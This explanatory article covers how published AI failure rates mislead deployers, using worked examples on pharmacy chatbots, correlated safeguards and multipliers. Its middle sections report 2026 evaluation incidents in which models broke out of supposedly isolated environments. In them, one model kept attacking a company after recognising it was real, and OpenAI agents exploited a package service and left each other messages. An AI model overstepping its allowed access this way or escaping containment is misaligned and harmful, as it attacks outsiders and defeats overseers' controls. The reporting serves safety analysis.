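|---|---|---|
| Answers per year | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong doses that pharmacists catch | 90% | None |
| Wrong doses that reach customers | 20 | 1,000 |

Customers receive 50 times as many wrong doses, although the chatbot is equally reliable in both columns. Wider use accounts for a factor of 5 and the missing pharmacists for a factor of 10. If the chain would have made the same choices either way, the published figure caused no extra harm and only the budget was wrong.

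Real estimates often multiply more quantities than these three, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the copyright liability of a chatbot platform that receives about 3.65 million queries a year. It assumes that about 1 per cent of queries are relevant jailbreak attempts, 1 per cent of those succeed, 1 success in 1,000 leads to a payment, and a typical payment is about $32,000. The liability comes to roughly $10,000 a year. If the true success rate were ten times the benchmark's figure, the liability would be roughly $100,000 a year.

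Yu and colleagues stress that their estimate is only an illustration. Its severity figure is probably too low, because they use the midpoint of the range of past court awards on a logarithmic scale. Expected harm depends on the average, which a few very large awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the reported spread, the average is about 13 times higher than the figure they use. A buyer who has checked the failure rate can therefore still underestimate the harm by using the cost of a typical failure.

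### How a stated figure affects checking

In the pharmacy example, the published figure was harmful mostly because it led the chain to stop checking answers. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the independent evidence justifies. It argues that reliance grows with each satisfactory answer, while severe failures are too rare to correct it.

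Suppose a pharmacist has heard that a chatbot's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but it is really 1 in 1,000. If she checks 100 answers, she has a 90 per cent chance of finding no mistakes (0.999¹⁰⁰), so her experience will usually seem to confirm the published figure. An understated figure is easier to detect when failures are common. If the chatbot were wrong in 1 answer in 10, she would almost certainly find a mistake within 100 answers.

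In the experiments that Kasneci and Kasneci summarise, people often accepted incorrect recommendations from AI systems, and showing them explanations didn't reliably fix this. Misleading confidence levels also made people worse at deciding when to rely on a system, and people had trouble noticing that the levels were misleading. Of these results, the one on confidence levels is the most relevant to published figures, but a confidence level applies to one answer, while a vendor's accuracy figure covers thousands. A buyer may also read the accuracy figure months before anyone uses the system. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

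A deployer could test whether a claimed accuracy figure changes how well its own staff catch errors. It would tell one randomly chosen group that the chatbot is 99 per cent accurate and another that it is 90 per cent accurate, give both groups the same answers with a planted error, and count how many in each group catch it. If the true detection rates were 50 and 60 per cent, the study would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The deployer would need to tell staff afterwards which figure was correct.

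When a published figure leads people to check less, the harm is greatest where they were good at catching errors. Suppose the figure leads staff to check one answer in ten, when they would otherwise have checked half. If they catch 90 per cent of the errors in the answers they check, the share of errors that reach customers rises from 55 to 91 per cent. If they catch only 14 per cent, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the share rises from 93 to 99 per cent.

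### Safeguards that fail together

Buyers can also become overconfident by combining figures that are each correct. Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01³).

Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three. They might all misread the same unusual language, for instance. That cause arises in 0.1 per cent of attempts, so the combined failure rate is:

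0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The safeguards now fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times the rate in the first calculation. Failures from other causes add less than one in a million to that rate. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference, and neither would improving the three safeguards against everything except the shared cause. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would halve the combined rate.

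Only testing the safeguards together can reveal that they tend to fail at the same time, because each one still fails 1 per cent of the time when tested alone. About 3,000 attempts without a joint failure would support a combined failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but nobody could realistically run the 3 million needed to support a rate of 1 in a million.

### Isolation failures in 2026

A claim that a test environment has no internet access implies an escape rate of zero. Developers rely on such claims when they switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability. In 2026, isolation failed in two very different ways, and SC Media warns against treating them as one story.

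| | Irregular's test environments | OpenAI's internal environment |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation claim | The models had no internet access | Network controls prevented unauthorised internet access |
| How it failed | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use |
| Check that might have caught it | Trying to reach an outside address | A sustained attempt to break out |

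Irregular ran the first kind of environment for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. Carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped expose the problem, as would monitoring the logs in real time.

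Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own escape. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The incidents involved six runs, each starting as an exercise in breaking into a fictional target to find a hidden string.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
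|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It broke into a real company with the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of production data | It recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | It considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

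The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the fault within two days of looking, but by then it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either, so the absence of complaints was no evidence that the isolation worked.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had an open connection. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be 1 in 100.

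The false claim of isolation weakened several protections at once, as the shared cause did in the example of the three safeguards. It made testing without the usual safeguards seem acceptable, and it probably made checking the network seem less urgent. The prompt repeated the claim, which also gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

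The fault also affected more than one developer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular acknowledged that internet access was "unintentionally made available", according to CyberScoop, and denied that any model had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Because the three developers used the same evaluator, they had less independent evidence of safe testing than three separate evaluators would have provided.

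The full extent of the problem is still unclear. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to one fault in a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three fictional scenarios. Both accounts could be true if the two companies use "scenario" differently. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's account did not include the total number of incidents.

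OpenAI's own environment had working network controls. Its agents could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, so they didn't need direct internet access. In July, agents found a new flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out of the environment. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

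OpenAI had several warnings before that:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team observed unauthorised internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took the service offline and blocked the routes they had used.
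- **7 July:** Hacking evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different flaw.

OpenAI's account of the repairs lists the fixes made on 5 and 6 July, but no attempt to break out of the repaired environment before the evaluations resumed. OpenAI therefore seems not to have tested the claim that the environment was isolated again. The environment would probably have passed a simple connection test, because the ordinary routes to the internet were closed. OpenAI needed testers, or other AI agents, to attack the permitted services for as long and as persistently as the models did.

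OpenAI's layers of protection weren't independent. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, and agents from separate runs left messages for one another in Artifactory. OpenAI now recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. It also recommends continuously trying to break them, because an unrelated change can reopen a gap. It stopped the evaluation and later stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations and planned more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors.

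OpenAI (2026) describes a third case, which involved no false claim of isolation. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a test so that they could download tools. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had named systems that were off limits but had not explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. It detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

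### When published figures are too pessimistic

Published figures can also overstate risk. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A rate measured without safeguards may therefore be far higher than customers would experience.

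Difficult test questions also produce higher failure rates than ordinary use does. OpenAI's challenging harassment prompts produced unsafe answers about 330 times as often as ordinary use did. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. This may be sensible when the benchmark's questions are easier than real ones, but it is clearly wrong when testers have selected the hardest questions.

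A buyer still needs evidence that a particular figure is conservative. The hundredfold reduction is itself a vendor's figure, and "can drop" may describe the best result. If the figure is accurate, turning the safeguards off makes attacks 100 times more likely. Isolation would then have to stop at least 99 in every 100 attacks for the test to be as safe for outsiders as running the protected model on the open internet.

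There is little causal evidence that unverified figures increase harm. The isolation failures show a plausible sequence in which people trusted a claim, removed protections and exposed outsiders to attack, but they are a handful of incidents without a comparison group. The survey of American hospitals counted how many had checked their predictive models locally but did not compare their patients' outcomes.

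A randomised study could provide stronger evidence. Researchers would give some hospitals only the vendor's figure and others the same figure with a local validation, then compare how the two groups used the system and how many cases were missed in each. Without such studies, the calculations can show how much harm a wrong figure would cause if buyers relied on it, but not how often buyers rely on such figures.

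### Choosing the vendor with the best figure

Even when every vendor tests honestly, a buyer who picks the product with the lowest published failure rate will tend to underestimate its true rate. Suppose ten vendors sell chatbots with the same true failure rate of 2 per cent, and each runs 200 independent tests. Vendors will find four failures on average, but some will find fewer by chance.

The chance that a vendor finds at least k failures is P(X ≥ k), where X is its number of failures. The lowest of the ten counts is at least k only if all ten are, which has a probability of P(X ≥ k)¹⁰. Adding these probabilities for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average lowest count:

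0.837 + 0.392 + 0.069 + 0.004 + … ≈ 1.3 failures

The lowest published rate therefore averages about 0.65 per cent (1.3 / 200). A buyer who chooses on that basis gets a chatbot that fails three times as often as advertised, even though every vendor reported its results honestly. If the vendors' chatbots do differ, the lowest figure is more likely to belong to a safer one, but it will still usually be too low.

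A vendor that runs the same test on ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result biases the published figure in its own favor, and outsiders can't see the other nine results.

Confidence bounds don't fully solve the problem. A vendor whose system fails 2 per cent of the time has a less than 2 per cent chance of finding no failures in 200 tests. If that happens, the vendor can report a 95 per cent upper bound of 1.5 per cent, which is below the true rate. Among ten such vendors, there is a 16 per cent chance that at least one will get this result. A buyer comparing all ten can correct for this by using a 99.5 per cent bound for each, which raises the bound after 200 tests without a failure to 2.6 per cent.

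Running more tests reduces the bias. With 2,000 tests per vendor, the lowest rate would average about 1.5 per cent. Running new tests on the winner alone is usually cheaper, and it avoids the bias because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

### How to derate a figure

A buyer who can't test a system yet can derate its published figure:

derated failure rate = published failure rate × safety multiplier

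In January 2026, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and proposed such multipliers for them. They found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks covered only known, predefined risks and 79 per cent reduced safety mainly to pass or fail. A multiplier would allow for gaps in coverage, unstable models and differences between the test and real use. They suggested basing it on how much risk the field of use can tolerate, or on experts' estimates of how much worse failures could plausibly become in deployment.

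Expert estimates may be all that is available for a new kind of system, but past results are a better basis where they exist. A deployer could choose a multiplier in four steps:

1. Collect earlier cases in which somebody measured both a published rate and a field rate, using the same definition of failure and the same denominator.
2. Divide each field rate by the published rate.
3. Sort the ratios from lowest to highest.
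4. Choose one high enough to cover most of them.

Suppose the chain has nine such ratios from earlier chatbots: 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.5, 3.2, 4.8 and 20. If the next chatbot is like the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions below, between or above these. It therefore has a 9 in 10 chance of not exceeding the largest ratio, 20, and an 8 in 10 chance of not exceeding the second largest, 4.8. For a 95 per cent chance that the next ratio won't exceed the largest, the chain would need at least 19 past ratios.

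The choice of multiplier determines whether the rate is within the chain's limit of 1 in 1,000. A multiplier of 4.8 raises the published rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,100, which is within the limit, but a multiplier of 20 raises it to 1 in 500, which exceeds the limit.

The past ratios have to come from similar figures. OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts would give a ratio of about 1/330 and its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would give 21, so an average of the two would be meaningless. If the published rate is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, and the buyer should multiply the upper confidence bound instead. The buyer should then calculate the past ratios from upper bounds too, to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice.

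No multiplier can account for a kind of failure that the vendor didn't test for. If a vendor has measured only how often its chatbot gives wrong doses, multiplying that rate by 20 doesn't show how often the chatbot reveals customers' prescriptions.

The result also depends on who sets the tolerable rate. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over this decision. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people but thought elected governments should make the final decision. A vendor that chooses both the multiplier and the tolerable rate can make almost any system pass. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, that safety margins could become "compliance theater".

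### The cost of too much caution

A large multiplier can also cause harm by keeping a good system out of use. Suppose the chain's pharmacists give a wrong dose in 1 telephone answer in 1,000, and the chain set the chatbot's limit to match. Over a million questions, the pharmacists would make 1,000 mistakes, and the chatbot would make roughly 400 if its ratio equaled the average of the nine past ratios, about 4.

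With a multiplier of 20, the chain would reject the chatbot, which on average would result in about 600 more wrong doses a year than accepting it would. But accepting it is risky, because at the worst of the nine ratios the chatbot would make 2,000 mistakes, twice as many as the pharmacists.

Applying the same large multiplier to every vendor also removes a reason for vendors to test carefully. A buyer could use a smaller multiplier for vendors that let outsiders reproduce their results, if such vendors' ratios have been lower in the past.

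The chain can avoid much of the gamble by using the multiplier only temporarily. While the chatbot's derated rate is above the limit, pharmacists could check each answer before a customer sees it. If the true rate were 1 in 500, they would have only about a 0.25 per cent chance of finding no wrong doses in the first 2,995 answers. The checks would take a few weeks of pharmacists' time, after which the chain could replace the multiplier with its own measurement.
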